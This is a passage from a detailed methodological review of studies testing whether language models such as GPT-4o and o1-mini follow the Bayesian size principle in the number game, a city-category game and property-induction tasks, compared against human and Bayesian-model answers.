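That comparison needs probabilities, which a single answer doesn't provide. Padmanabhan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, so a model gives the same answer whether the probability of "yes" is 0.51 or 0.99. They also reduced the human data to the majority vote for each number, and counted their Bayesian model's answer as yes when the probability was 0.5 or above. Reducing probabilities to yes or no hides narrowing even in an ideal learner. With the two hypotheses above, the probability of 12 is only 0.12 after one example, so the answer is already no and stays no as the probability falls further.

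Bazigaran and Sohn instead asked every question ten times and averaged the answers, which reveals large differences in probability but not small ones. If the true probability of a yes is 5%, ten trials will produce no yes about 60% of the time. The results also depend on the temperature setting, since raising it makes less probable words more likely to appear. At temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly every number or none of them, and its answers became less extreme at higher temperatures.

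The share of yes answers also probably doesn't measure how confident a model is. If a model judges that a number has a 60% chance of belonging, "yes" is the best answer every time, so it may say yes in ten runs out of ten. Asking the model to randomise its answers in proportion to its confidence would probably not help. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly asked models from the Gemini and Qwen3 families for a single random choice, and the results did not match the requested distributions. The models seemed to favour "up" when asked to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, and such failures persisted in larger or more advanced models. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, likewise conclude that current models lack a working internal sampler. If a developer gives access to the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next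 word, reading them directly at least avoids the noise of ten trials.

### Comparing whole patterns of answers

To compare yes-rates across all 100 numbers, Bazigaran and Sohn use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. They calculated it for each set of examples and averaged the results.

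A hundred yes-rates need not add up to 1, so they have to be converted into a probability distribution, and Bazigaran and Sohn don't explain how they did this. One option is to divide each yes-rate by the total. Another is to treat the yes-rate and no-rate for each number as a separate distribution and average the 100 divergences. The two methods can give very different results. If one model accepts only the number 2 and another accepts all seven powers of 2, dividing by the total gives a divergence of 0.69, while averaging over numbers gives 0.06 because the models agree on 94 of the 100 numbers.

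Bazigaran and Sohn report an average divergence of 0.56 between OpenAI's o1-mini and their standard Bayesian model. An average that high would be hard to reach by averaging over numbers, so they probably divided each number's yes-rate by the sum of the yes-rates. If so, their measure doesn't reflect the overall yes-rate, and a model that answers yes to every number 10% of the time would get the same score as one that always answers yes.

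A divergence also doesn't show whether a model generalised too broadly or too narrowly. To find out, researchers check which of several versions of a Bayesian learner comes closest to the model's answers. Bazigaran and Sohn fitted one version with the size-based likelihood and another with the 1-or-0 likelihood of weak sampling.

### Estimating how much size counts

A finer method is to estimate how much the likelihood depends on size, which is what θ measures in the mixture from Navarro and colleagues. The mixture adds θ/|h|, which depends on size, to (1 − θ)/100, which doesn't. Their motivating example is someone learning how strong beer is. Four Australian beers of about 4.5% are not four independent draws from all the beers in the world, especially if two are the same brand. A cautious learner might count them as one or two draws, and θ is roughly the share of examples that the learner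 counts as independent.

With "powers of 2" and "even numbers" as the only hypotheses and equal priors, θ has the following effect:

| θ | Factor by which each example favours powers of 2 | Probability of 12 after one example | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
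| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A θ of 0.5 is much closer to strong sampling than to weak sampling because 1/7 is much larger than 1/100. Ten yes-or-no answers per number could hardly distinguish 0.5 from 1, but they could distinguish either from 0.

Bazigaran and Sohn include a parameter α (alpha) that works like θ but also accounts for careless answering. For an example that fits the hypothesis, their likelihood is α/|h| + (1 − α)/100, the same mixture as with θ. But an example that doesn't fit has a likelihood of (1 − α)/100 instead of 0, and a new number outside the hypothesis gets a yes with probability 1 − α. No value of α describes a careful learner who assumes weak sampling, because an α near 0 removes the effect of size but also predicts a yes to almost everything. The value of α would therefore be poor evidence for or against weak sampling.

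*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) keeps careless answering out of the likelihood. Its lapse rate λ (lambda) applies only to the final answer:

P(yes) = (1 − λ) × P_model(yes) + λ/2

The learner's beliefs don't change, but a fraction λ of its answers are fair coin flips. θ therefore only has to describe sampling. Because the coin flips favour neither answer, the formula doesn't describe a model with a general bias towards yes, which would need another parameter.

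### Which hypotheses are on the list

Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, point out that tests of the size principle have usually required additional assumptions. In the number game, the most important assumption is the list of hypotheses, because it determines which hypothesis that fits the examples is the smallest.

Padmanabhan and colleagues scored answers against Tenenbaum's 33 rules and left out the intervals, while Bazigaran and Sohn included every interval, down to single numbers. Suppose a model sees 16 and accepts only 16. With only the rules, the smallest hypothesis that fits is "powers of 4", and the model's F1 against it is 0.4. With intervals included, the smallest is the interval that contains only 16, so the model gets a perfect score without generalising at all.

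Using only rules also limits which examples can be tested. Padmanabhan and colleagues needed at least two rules that fit each set, so they kept 146 of the 255 sets in the human data. A set such as 15, 39 and 35 doesn't qualify, because "odd numbers" is the only one of the 33 rules that fits it.

*CogGym* (2026), a project that compares people and models on many psychological experiments, gave the same set to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. All ten runs of each model accepted 41, compared with 2 of the 11 people (18%) who judged it. The researchers chose this case for its unusually large disagreement and don't present it as typical. In their interpretation, people weigh the rule "odd numbers" against closeness to the examples, while the models settle on the first compact rule that fits.

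The models may still have followed the size principle. The smallest interval that fits runs from 15 to 39, has 25 members and excludes 41, so a learner who always chose the smallest hypothesis would reject 41. But an ideal learner averages over all the hypotheses, and most of the intervals that fit extend past 41. If half the prior is shared equally among the 33 rules and half among the 5,050 intervals, strong sampling gives 41 a probability of about 0.9. On this list, the models therefore answer as an ideal learner would, while people generalise too narrowly.

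### Asking about the hypotheses directly

Researchers can also skip the 100 queries and ask the model to rate how likely "powers of 2" and "even numbers" are as explanations of the examples. Under strong sampling, the ratio of the two ratings should grow roughly sevenfold with each example. This method avoids having to infer the model's hypotheses from its answers. However, the question supplies "powers of 2", which the model might never have generated on its own, so it tests how the model weighs hypotheses but not whether it finds them.

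Asking the model to state a rule in its own words avoids giving the answer away and can turn up hypotheses the researchers didn't list. In the *CogGym* case, every run gave the same justification, that the earlier numbers were all odd and so was 41. But a single stated rule doesn't show how much weight the model gives to the alternatives, so a growing preference can't be detected until the stated rule changes. The stated rule may also differ from the one the model's other answers follow. A few more yes-or-no questions can check this, since a model that explains its answer with "odd numbers" should accept 77 and 93 as well as 41.

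## Do models narrow their guesses when simply shown more examples?

In experiments published in April 2025, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that most models did not narrow their guesses when simply shown more examples. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all five.

The plain prompt used the wording from the human experiment. One question, for example, was whether a program that had produced 64 and 96 would also produce 49. Every model answered 14,600 questions about numbers, 100 for each of 146 sets of examples.

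### Four numbers that end in 3

One of the sets was 93, 43, 83 and 53. Of the 33 rules on Tenenbaum's list, only two fit all four: "odd numbers", with 50 members, and "numbers ending in 3", with 10. If the program drew from all the odd numbers, the chance that all four draws would end in 3 would be (10/50)⁴, or 1 in 625.

Suppose the numbers arrived one at a time, in that order, and a learner gave all 33 rules equal priors. Under strong sampling, the probability that 47 belongs would be 0.13 after the first number, 0.04 after the second, 0.008 after the third and 0.002 after the fourth.

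People and the Bayesian model strongly favoured "numbers ending in 3" for this set. GPT-4o with the plain prompt did not, and neither did a random baseline that took the majority of 30 coin flips for each query. The baseline's answer was yes 57% of the time, about what one would expect if ties counted as yes. Random answers match "odd numbers" better because that rule covers more numbers.

### The same game with cities

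Numbers may be an unfair test, because a model can get the arithmetic wrong whether or not it takes a concept's size into account. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore built a second game from cities, which are common in the news articles and other text that models learn from. They started with a database of 48,000 cities, kept the 500 mentioned most often in web text, and then replaced ambiguous names such as Nice and Victoria with cities from groups that had few cities. They wrote 18 hypotheses about properties such as geography and population, ranging in size from "Oceania", with 12 of the 500 cities, to "northern hemisphere", with 449.

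One set consists of Mumbai, Lagos, Jakarta and Guangzhou. Four hypotheses fit: cities with at least ten million people (41 members), cities in the tropics (108), cities in developing countries (180) and cities in the eastern hemisphere (255). Under strong sampling, the likelihood of the ten-million hypothesis is 48 times that of the tropics hypothesis and about 1,500 times that of the eastern hemisphere hypothesis.

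Padmanabhan and colleagues made 50 such sets of four cities and also used the first one, two and three cities of each as smaller sets. They dropped the sets that fitted only one hypothesis, which left 181.

The city game also has weaknesses. No people played it, so we don't know how much people would narrow their guesses. The list of hypotheses leaves out individual countries and US states, such as "cities in Texas". And which hypothesis counts as smallest can depend on which cities are among the 500 listed. "Tropics" has 108 members and "Asia" 111, so for some sets of tropical Asian cities the scoring would treat "tropics" as the smaller concept, though most people would probably think of Asia first. Four examples favour "tropics" by a factor of only 1.1, so an ideal learner would hardly distinguish the two.

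### Plain-prompt results

In the number game, people favored the smallest hypothesis more strongly as the number of examples grew. The Bayesian model almost always favored it. The language models' scores stayed low in both games. In most cases, their answers matched the smallest hypothesis no better than the random baseline or one that always answered yes, and the match mostly did not improve with more examples. GPT-4o was a slight exception, doing about as well as the baselines with one or two examples and marginally better with three or four.

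How often each system said yes gives some idea of what went wrong:

| System | Yes answers, numbers | Yes answers, cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 24% | not tested |
| Bayesian model | 12% | 23% |
| Random baseline | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 85% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the models answered yes most of the time with the plain prompt. On numbers, that is true only of Llama and, barely, of Mistral. Llama accepted three and a half times as many numbers as people did, while GPT-3.5 accepted a sixth as many. A change that made models more cautious would therefore improve Llama's results but worsen GPT-3.5's.

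How often a model answered yes also depended on the game. GPT-3.5 answered yes 4% of the time on numbers and 42% on cities, and GPT-4o 34% and 85%. Part of the rise occurred because the city categories tend to cover a larger share of the items, which also roughly doubled the Bayesian model's rate. But GPT-4o's rate rose much more than that.

GPT-4o may have used the broadest hypothesis that fitted each set of examples. "Northern hemisphere" fits 125 of the 181 sets, and no other hypothesis has more than 392 members, so a model that always accepted every city in the broadest fitting hypothesis would answer yes to between 62% and 86% of the queries. GPT-4o's 85% is just inside that range. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have taken the question literally, since a program that "produces cities" could produce any city and the prompt never mentions a rule. The average alone isn't enough to distinguish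 these explanations. However, the number prompt doesn't mention a rule either, and people who read the same wording still inferred one.

There is little evidence from newer models. Bazigaran and Sohn report that the models they tested needed more examples than people did before generalising, which seems closer to GPT-3.5's error than Llama's. The CogGym case involved models from 2026, but only one rule fitted the examples, so it can't show whether the models prefer large or small rules.

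### Did the models know the properties?

To see whether ignorance of the properties explained the results, Padmanabhan and colleagues questioned the models directly. Some questions were about single items, such as whether 2 is an even number or whether Kinshasa is a capital city. Others were about whole sets, such as whether 16 and 32 are both divisible by 4. They scored the answers with F1 and averaged the scores:

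| Model | Single numbers | Sets of numbers | Single cities | Sets of cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

For comparison, a model that answered yes to every question about single items would average about 0.21 on numbers and 0.41 on cities. Mistral's average on numbers was 0.38, not far above that. It scored 0.67 on "odd numbers", the same as it would get by calling every number odd, and only 0.18 on "numbers ending in 0". Llama scored 0.93 on powers of 2 but 0 on squares. Gaps in knowledge could well explain some of what these two models did in the number game.

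It doesn't explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 on both "odd numbers" and "numbers ending in 3", yet did not strongly favour the smaller rule after seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53. Its lowest score was 0.80, for powers of 6, 8 and 10. Each of those rules has three members, and missing one lowers the score to 0.80.

The score of 0.78 on whole sets leaves some doubt, because finding a concept in the number game means finding a property that all the examples share. If two rules fit a set and the model accepts both plus a third that doesn't fit, its F1 for that set is 0.8, so GPT-4o was making roughly one mistake of this kind per set. Such a mistake might not matter in the game, though missing the smallest rule would.

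The city results make ignorance less plausible as a general explanation. Every model scored at least 0.81 on cities, including the two that did badly on numbers, but their guesses still didn't clearly narrow with the plain prompt. Padmanabhan and colleagues found no relation between what the models knew and how sensitive they were to suspicious coincidences. They suspect that the models have the knowledge but don't use it to form the relevant hypotheses. In support of this, GPT-4o came close to people's answers in the number game once the prompt listed each number's properties, even though it already knew nearly all of them.

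### When more examples weaken a conclusion

Psychologists have studied a related effect in how people reason about categories. In a property induction task, people learn that one or more categories have an unfamiliar property, such as sesamoid bones, and judge whether another category has it too. Each of these facts is called a premise. More premises usually make a conclusion more convincing, but sometimes they make it less convincing, an effect called premise non-monotonicity. For example, people think buffalo are more likely to have a property after hearing that brown bears have it than after hearing that brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears all do.

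The size principle can produce this narrowing. Suppose a property belongs either to bears, of which there are eight kinds, or to a group of 80 kinds of large mammal that includes both bears and buffalo, and that the larger group starts out ten times as probable. After brown bears are the only example, strong sampling favours "bears" by 10 to 1, which cancels the prior, so the probability that buffalo have the property is 0.5. After three kinds of bear, strong sampling favours "bears" by 1,000 to 1, and the probability for buffalo drops to 0.01. Under weak sampling, it would stay at 0.91 in both cases.

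Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested eleven known effects of this general kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 110 people. They built 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-4 matched people on most of the effects that people reliably showed. Han and colleagues identify non-monotonicity as the notable exception.

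In half of the non-monotonicity pairs, the conclusion was about a whole category. For example, one argument concluded that all birds have a property because crows and peacocks have it, and the other added rabbits to the evidence. People preferred the shorter argument for mammals, birds and vehicles, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs for mammals and birds.

The other half of the pairs had a specific conclusion. In one pair, the shorter argument was that bees have a property because flies have it, and the longer one had the extra premise that orangutans have it. People preferred the shorter argument for birds and vehicles but had no reliable preference for mammals. GPT-4 preferred the longer argument in all three domains. Its explanation for the bee pair was that a property found in two such different animals was more likely to extend to bees. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) showed no reliable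 preference on these pairs, and its answers across the experiment seemed to depend on superficial features such as the order of the arguments.

Padmanabhan and colleagues cite this work as an earlier sign of the insensitivity they found, and say the models received only the task instructions. But the GPT-4 prompt used for the main results also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, so these failures occurred with chain of thought.

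The pairs are also a poor test of the size principle, because the added premise comes from outside the narrow category. Suppose a learner's only hypotheses are "flies", "insects" and "animals". After hearing about flies, the learner can't rule out that only flies have the property. After also hearing about orangutans, only "animals" is left, so bees must have the property. This learner would agree with GPT-4. People's preference makes more sense if they assume that someone is choosing the facts to be helpful, as Han and colleagues suggest. A helpful person arguing that bees have a property would have no reason to mention orangutans.

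The bear example tests the size principle, and Han and colleagues tried it once on each model. GPT-4 rated the argument with three bears slightly stronger, on the grounds that it showed the property in "a wider range of animals". GPT-3.5 rated it moderately stronger. Both answers go against the size principle, but each is a single response from a 2023 model, and Han and colleagues call such responses little more than anecdotal.

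GPT-4 did better on another of their comparisons. Finding a property in hippos and hamsters is stronger evidence that all mammals have it than finding it in hippos and rhinos, which might share it only because they are large. GPT-4 reliably preferred the more varied premises when the conclusion was about all mammals or all birds, while people showed no reliable preference. Strong sampling predicts GPT-4's choice, but weak sampling can too, because a hamster with the property rules out "large mammals" however the examples were chosen.

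Later studies have run tests similar to the bear comparison, but not the same one. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, gave 12 instruction-trained models about 95,000 questions on how a new fact affects a conclusion. In one example, the premises that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented creature, is a cat suggest that Wumoxes sleep in trees. Learning that leopards, which are also cats, sleep in trees should strengthen this conclusion, while learning that cheetahs, also cats, don't should weaken it. The models generally did better with facts that strengthened a conclusion than with facts that weakened it, and the best overall F1 score was about 0.64.

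This fits GPT-4's tendency to treat any additional example as support. But the cheetahs are a counterexample, whereas polar bears and grizzly bears are positive examples. A model could learn to lower its confidence after counterexamples and still fail to infer from three bears in a row that the property may be limited to bears.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether models form the narrow categories in the first place. They further trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight invented entities. The sentences never named any categories, but some entities shared more properties than others. When the models learned a new property of one entity, they predicted it for that entity's closest relative more strongly than they predicted properties of entities from other categories. This difference disappeared when the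 training text left out the shared properties. Next-word prediction can therefore produce categories like "bears". But each new property came with only one entity, so the experiment did not test whether more examples from the same category would make the models less likely to extend the property beyond that category.

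## What do Bayesian models fitted to language models' answers show?

Tenenbaum removed parts of his Bayesian learner one at a time to see which parts people's answers depended on. In a study published in December 2025, Bazigaran and Sohn did the same with the answers of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that has since been superseded. Removing the size principle made the learner worse at predicting o1-mini's answers and slightly better at predicting people's. The details of the fits suggest a more modest conclusion than that o1-mini follows the size principle more closely than people do. That would also be odd, given how little evidence of the principle Padmanabhan and colleagues found in five other models.

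### The learner and its variants

Bazigaran and Sohn gave o1-mini all 255 example sets from the human dataset, which with ten runs per question produced 255,000 yes-or-no answers.

Their Bayesian learner considers both rules and intervals, and its rule bias, λ, is the share of the prior that goes to rules. (Other researchers use λ for the lapse rate, which is unrelated.) The rules divide this share equally, and the intervals divide the rest. In the baseline version, λ is 0.5, but each rule still starts out much more probable than each interval because there are far fewer rules. With Tenenbaum's 33 rules and 5,050 intervals, each rule starts out about 153 times as probable as each interval.

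Suppose the only example is 10. Four of Tenenbaum's rules contain it: even numbers, multiples of 5, multiples of 10 and powers of 10. Together they get 71% of the posterior, and intervals get the rest. The interval that contains only 10 has the highest likelihood, because a program limited to that number would be certain to produce it. But its prior is so low that it gets less than 1% of the posterior.

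The three variants each change part of this calculation. The binary-likelihood variant replaces the size principle with the likelihood for weak sampling. The maximum a posteriori variant uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior instead of averaging over hypotheses. The maximum-likelihood variant also uses a single hypothesis, but chooses it without using the prior. The table shows what each version would predict after the single example 10, using Tenenbaum's rules. It also shows the average Jensen-Shannon divergences that Bazigaran and Sohn report across all the sets, where lower values mean a better fit.

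| Version of the learner | Prediction after the example 10 | Divergence from o1-mini | Divergence from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 100: 0.71; 20: 0.41; 11: 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Baseline with fitted parameters | Depends on the fit | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Binary likelihood | 100: 0.41; 20: 0.83; 11: 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Maximum a posteriori | Only 1, 10 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Maximum likelihood | Only 10 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

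The standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02, so most of the differences are too large to be chance variation between example sets.

### Why people seem to do without the size principle

Removing the size principle from the Bayesian learner reduced its divergence from people's answers only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33, which is weak evidence that people ignore size. When Bazigaran and Sohn fitted the parameters of the full learner, which includes the size principle, to the human data, the divergence fell to 0.30. They kept the parameters fixed in the binary-likelihood variant, which lacks the size principle, so we don't know how well it would have done with the same fitting.

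Careless answers may also have helped the variant. The fitted lapse rate for people was 15%, meaning that this learner still says yes to a number outside the concept 15% of the time. Suppose a group of people infer "powers of 2" from 2, 16 and 4, accept all seven powers, and also accept each of the other 93 numbers 15% of the time. If each yes-rate is divided by the sum of all the yes-rates, as the study probably did, these stray answers make up two thirds of the distribution.

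We can compare this group with two learners that never answer carelessly, have only "powers of 2" and "even numbers" as hypotheses, and give them equal priors. The group's divergence is 0.41 from the learner that assumes strong sampling and 0.26 from the one that assumes weak sampling. The weak-sampling learner fits better, even though these people follow the size principle perfectly, because it spreads its predictions over more numbers and so covers more of the careless answers. Whether this happened in the study depends on how much carelessness the baseline allowed for, which the paper doesn't make clear.

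Human answers are also noisy because only about ten people judged each number for a given set. If every number had a true yes-rate of 15%, ten answers per number would produce an average divergence of about 0.14 from the true rates by chance alone. A divergence of 0.30 may therefore be a better fit than it looks.

The usual way to estimate the most a theory could explain is to split the participants into two groups and measure how well one group's answers predict the other's. *CogGym* does this for its 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. On the text experiments, one half's answers accounted for 93% of the variance in the other half's, while the best of 50 language models accounted for 59%. Bazigaran and Sohn give no comparable figure for the number game, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.30 a better theory could explain.

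### What o1-mini does with one example

People and o1-mini differed most strikingly when they saw only one example. Given 15, 10 or 43 alone, people accepted some numbers close to the example and some that shared a property with it. Their answers resembled the baseline learner's, whereas o1-mini accepted only the example itself.

With more examples, o1-mini did generalise. After the examples 70 and 15, its answers followed a rule that fitted both numbers, as people's did, and after three examples its answers also mostly followed rules. By four examples, its average divergence from the baseline learner was about the same as people's, which hardly depended on the number of examples.

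The one-example sets could account for much of the success of the maximum-likelihood variant. The list of hypotheses includes each single number as an interval, so after one example this variant accepts only that example, as o1-mini tends to do. A model that accepts only 10 after seeing 10 would have a divergence of 0.81 from the baseline learner and 0 from the maximum-likelihood variant. If o1-mini responded this way to every one-example set, such sets would need to make up only about a sixth of the data to explain the whole improvement from 0.56 to 0.42. Bazigaran and Sohn confirm that the variant's fit improved substantially on these sets.

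Sets with a single example cannot fully explain the effect of removing the size principle. When a model repeats its single example, its answers are already so far from the baseline that the binary-likelihood variant can hardly fit them worse. The divergence rises from 0.81 to 0.91 for the example 10 and from 0.90 to 0.93 for 43. The average rise for o1-mini was 0.09, so the sets with two or more examples must have contributed to it as well.

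After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, a learner with the baseline prior gives 12 a probability of 0.002 under strong sampling. Under weak sampling the probability is 0.54, because "even numbers" and the long intervals remain plausible. The binary-likelihood variant, which assumes weak sampling, will therefore be a poor fit to the answers of a model that infers "multiples of 10". This is the study's best evidence that o1-mini prefers small concepts when it has several examples.

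However, the preference could also come from a prior that strongly favours small sets, and none of the variants combines weak sampling with such a prior. The study also did not report how much removing the size principle worsened the fit to o1-mini's answers separately for each number of examples, which would help show whether the preference grows with more examples.

### An extreme size principle, or repetition?

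Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini fails to generalise from one example because it relies heavily on maximum likelihood. On that reading, o1-mini follows the size principle to an extreme, choosing the smallest set that contains the example because no prior favours a larger one. But a model that just repeats the example would give the same answers.

Repetition and maximum likelihood predict different answers when there are more examples. After seeing 15 and 70, a model that only repeats its examples would accept only those two numbers, whereas o1-mini found a rule. This counts against repetition as a general account of o1-mini's behaviour. But it only weakly supports maximum likelihood, because the maximum-likelihood variant's success here depends on which sets are in its list of hypotheses. The list includes every set of one number, but its only sets of two are neighbours such as 15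 and 16. If it also included the set containing just 15 and 70, the variant would choose that set and would not generalise to any other number.

The change from one example to two is also a poor test of the size principle, because any learner who held the hypothesis "only 15" after the first example would have to broaden its guesses when 70 was added. The smallest hypothesis on Tenenbaum's list that fits both numbers is the 20 multiples of 5.

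A strong sampler can also come to accept only 10, but it needs more than one example. If a program that is allowed to repeat itself keeps producing 10, each repetition favours "only 10" over "powers of 10" by a factor of three, because the second rule could have produced 1 or 100 instead. With the baseline prior, "only 10" overtakes "powers of 10" after the fifth 10 in a row, so o1-mini responded to one 10 roughly as this learner would respond to five. Presenting the same number repeatedly would be a simple way to test whether a model weighs size against a prior or just repeats its example. A model that weighs size against a prior should become less willing to accept 100 with each repetition, while one that repeats its example would reject 100 from the start.

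o1-mini might also be answering cautiously. If it says yes only when it assigns a number a probability above one half of belonging, it will reject numbers that are fairly plausible. With that threshold, the baseline learner would accept only 10 and 100 after the example 10, which is almost the same as repeating the example. After 43, however, it would accept every number from the upper 30s to about 50, because fewer small rules contain 43 and intervals therefore carry more of the posterior. A threshold of one half is therefore not enough to explain why o1-mini accepted only 43, unless its prior also differs from the baseline's. A much stricter threshold could explain it.

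The question's wording may encourage this kind of strictness. A model might reasonably answer no to every other number because one example doesn't establish a pattern, whereas a person asked to guess will usually guess anyway. The study can't separate a strict criterion from a narrow concept, because all the variants convert the probability that a number belongs directly into the probability of a yes.

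### Does o1-mini think only in rules?

Bazigaran and Sohn found that the best-fitting rule bias (λ) was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. A λ of 1 gives intervals no prior probability. Bazigaran and Sohn take this as a sign that o1-mini relies on mathematical rules and makes little use of closeness between numbers, which people use readily.

When the examples are 10 and 3, a learner with Tenenbaum's list has to generalize by closeness, using intervals, because none of his 33 rules contains both numbers. The baseline learner gives a probability of 0.88 to 11, 0.41 to 20 and 0.23 to 30. People's answers showed a similar gradual decline, but o1-mini's did not.

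The lack of a gradient fits a rule-based learner, but it also fits any learner that answers from one hypothesis at a time. For example, the maximum-likelihood variant would choose the interval from 3 to 10, accept every number in it and reject 11, so its answers would show no gradient even though it used an interval.

The two explanations of o1-mini's behaviour also conflict, so they cannot both describe the same learner. The maximum-likelihood account needs single-number intervals to explain why o1-mini accepts only 10 after seeing 10, but the rule-bias account removes those intervals. With a λ of 1, a learner who has seen only 43 would give 53 a probability of 1, because "odd numbers", "primes" and "numbers ending in 3" all contain it. This is about as far from o1-mini's actual answers as possible. Each fit was better than the baseline on average, but for different reasons.

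The fitted values also cause a problem for sets such as 10 and 3. The best fit for o1-mini had a λ of 1 and a lapse rate of 0. With Tenenbaum's rules, every hypothesis would then have a posterior of zero, and the learner could make no prediction. A lapse rate slightly above 0 would avoid the division by zero, but the most probable hypothesis would, strangely, be "powers of 10", with the 3 treated as a mistake. Bazigaran and Sohn don't explain how they handled such cases, and their list of rules may differ from Tenenbaum's. Still, a λ of 1 probably reflects the average fit across many sets more than how o1-mini treats any particular one.

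The paper notes that its list of hypotheses contains only simple rules. If o1-mini sometimes uses a more complicated one, such as "one more than a multiple of 7", the fit will treat its answers as errors or attribute them to another hypothesis. o1-mini may well use such rules, since the human dataset includes many concepts of this kind.

### Averaging over hypotheses or over people

Versions of the Bayesian learner that average over hypotheses fitted people's answers much better than versions that use a single hypothesis. For o1-mini, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once, perhaps because its memory is limited. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because the human yes-rates average over different people.

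Suppose ten people see the number 43, and each considers only one hypothesis. Three think of "numbers ending in 3", three of "numbers near 43", two of "primes" and two of "odd numbers". Seven of the ten then accept 53, and three accept 44. The group's rates of acceptance are graded, as they would be if each person had averaged over all four hypotheses.

Ten runs of o1-mini, by contrast, may well all give the same answer. *CogGym* found that repeated answers from language models vary less than people's. To compare whole distributions, it therefore also asked the models to state how answers would be distributed over the response options. Asking for such distributions in the number game, or reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, would test more fairly whether a model averages over hypotheses.

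A language model's answers could closely fit a Bayesian model even if the language model doesn't keep a list of hypotheses and weigh them by size. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* uses a neural network trained to imitate a Bayesian learner's predictions, a process called distillation. If the examples were drawn from the concept, the network can learn to take that into account without being told, because doing so improves its predictions. The fits to o1-mini likewise describe its answers, and "limited memory" is one of many mechanisms that could produce them.

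### The other models

The other models that Bazigaran and Sohn tested generalised less than o1-mini and in a less structured way. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to generalise beyond its examples, even when given several. Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly every number or none. An OpenAI model showed some generalisation, which varied little with temperature. This model is listed as GPT-4o in the paper's main text but as GPT-4o-mini in the appendix, so it isn't clear which one produced the result.

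The paper illustrates these models' answers with selected example sets but doesn't report how well the Bayesian variants fitted them. The finding that removing the size principle worsens the fit therefore comes from o1-mini alone. That isn't enough evidence to generalize to all language models, especially as the other models behaved so differently on the same task.

### Evaluating, generating and extending rules

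According to its abstract, *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models* (May 2026) used three probes of what models infer from examples and found that models assume strong sampling by default. It also reports a gap between how models evaluate and generate hypotheses, and a failure to extend rules to ranges that the examples don't cover. If the strong-sampling finding holds up, it is better evidence for the size principle than the o1-mini fits, because it concerns the sampling assumption itself.

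The gap between evaluating and generating hypotheses affects how we interpret fitted models, because these models assume that every hypothesis is available from the start. For example, a language model could weigh hypotheses exactly as strong sampling requires but generate "powers of 2" in only 70% of its runs, leaving "even numbers" as its only hypothesis in the other 30%. After 2, 16 and 4, it would accept 12 with a probability of 0.003 in the runs that generate "powers of 2" and 1 in the others, for an average of 0.30.

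If we then fitted Navarro and colleagues' mixture of strong and weak sampling, assuming both hypotheses were always available, we would estimate θ at about 0.03. This is very close to weak sampling, even though the model weighed the hypotheses perfectly. Further examples would reduce the average only if they made the model more likely to think of the smaller rule. Asking the model to rate both rules would reveal the strong sampling that its yes-or-no answers did not show.

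The failure to extend rules is harder to interpret, because a learner who follows the size principle may also hesitate to extend them. Given the examples 10, 20 and 30, a learner who infers "multiples of 10" should accept 90. But the examples also fit "multiples of 10 up to 30", which has three members instead of ten. If the program could have produced any multiple of 10 up to 100, the chance that three draws would all be 30 or less is 27 in 1,000. Strong sampling therefore favours the narrower rule by a factor of about 37, and the learner accepts 90 only if it has a prior against such cut-off rules.

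People seem to have such a prior, or at least behave as if they do when the examples are well spread out. In Tenenbaum's experiment, people who saw 60, 80, 10 and 30 extended the concept to the other multiples of 10. Those examples gave them little reason to stop at 80. "Multiples of 10 up to 80" has eight of the ten members, so under the size principle four examples favor it over "multiples of 10" by a factor of only 2.4. A fair comparison between models and people would need examples that cover the same part of the range.

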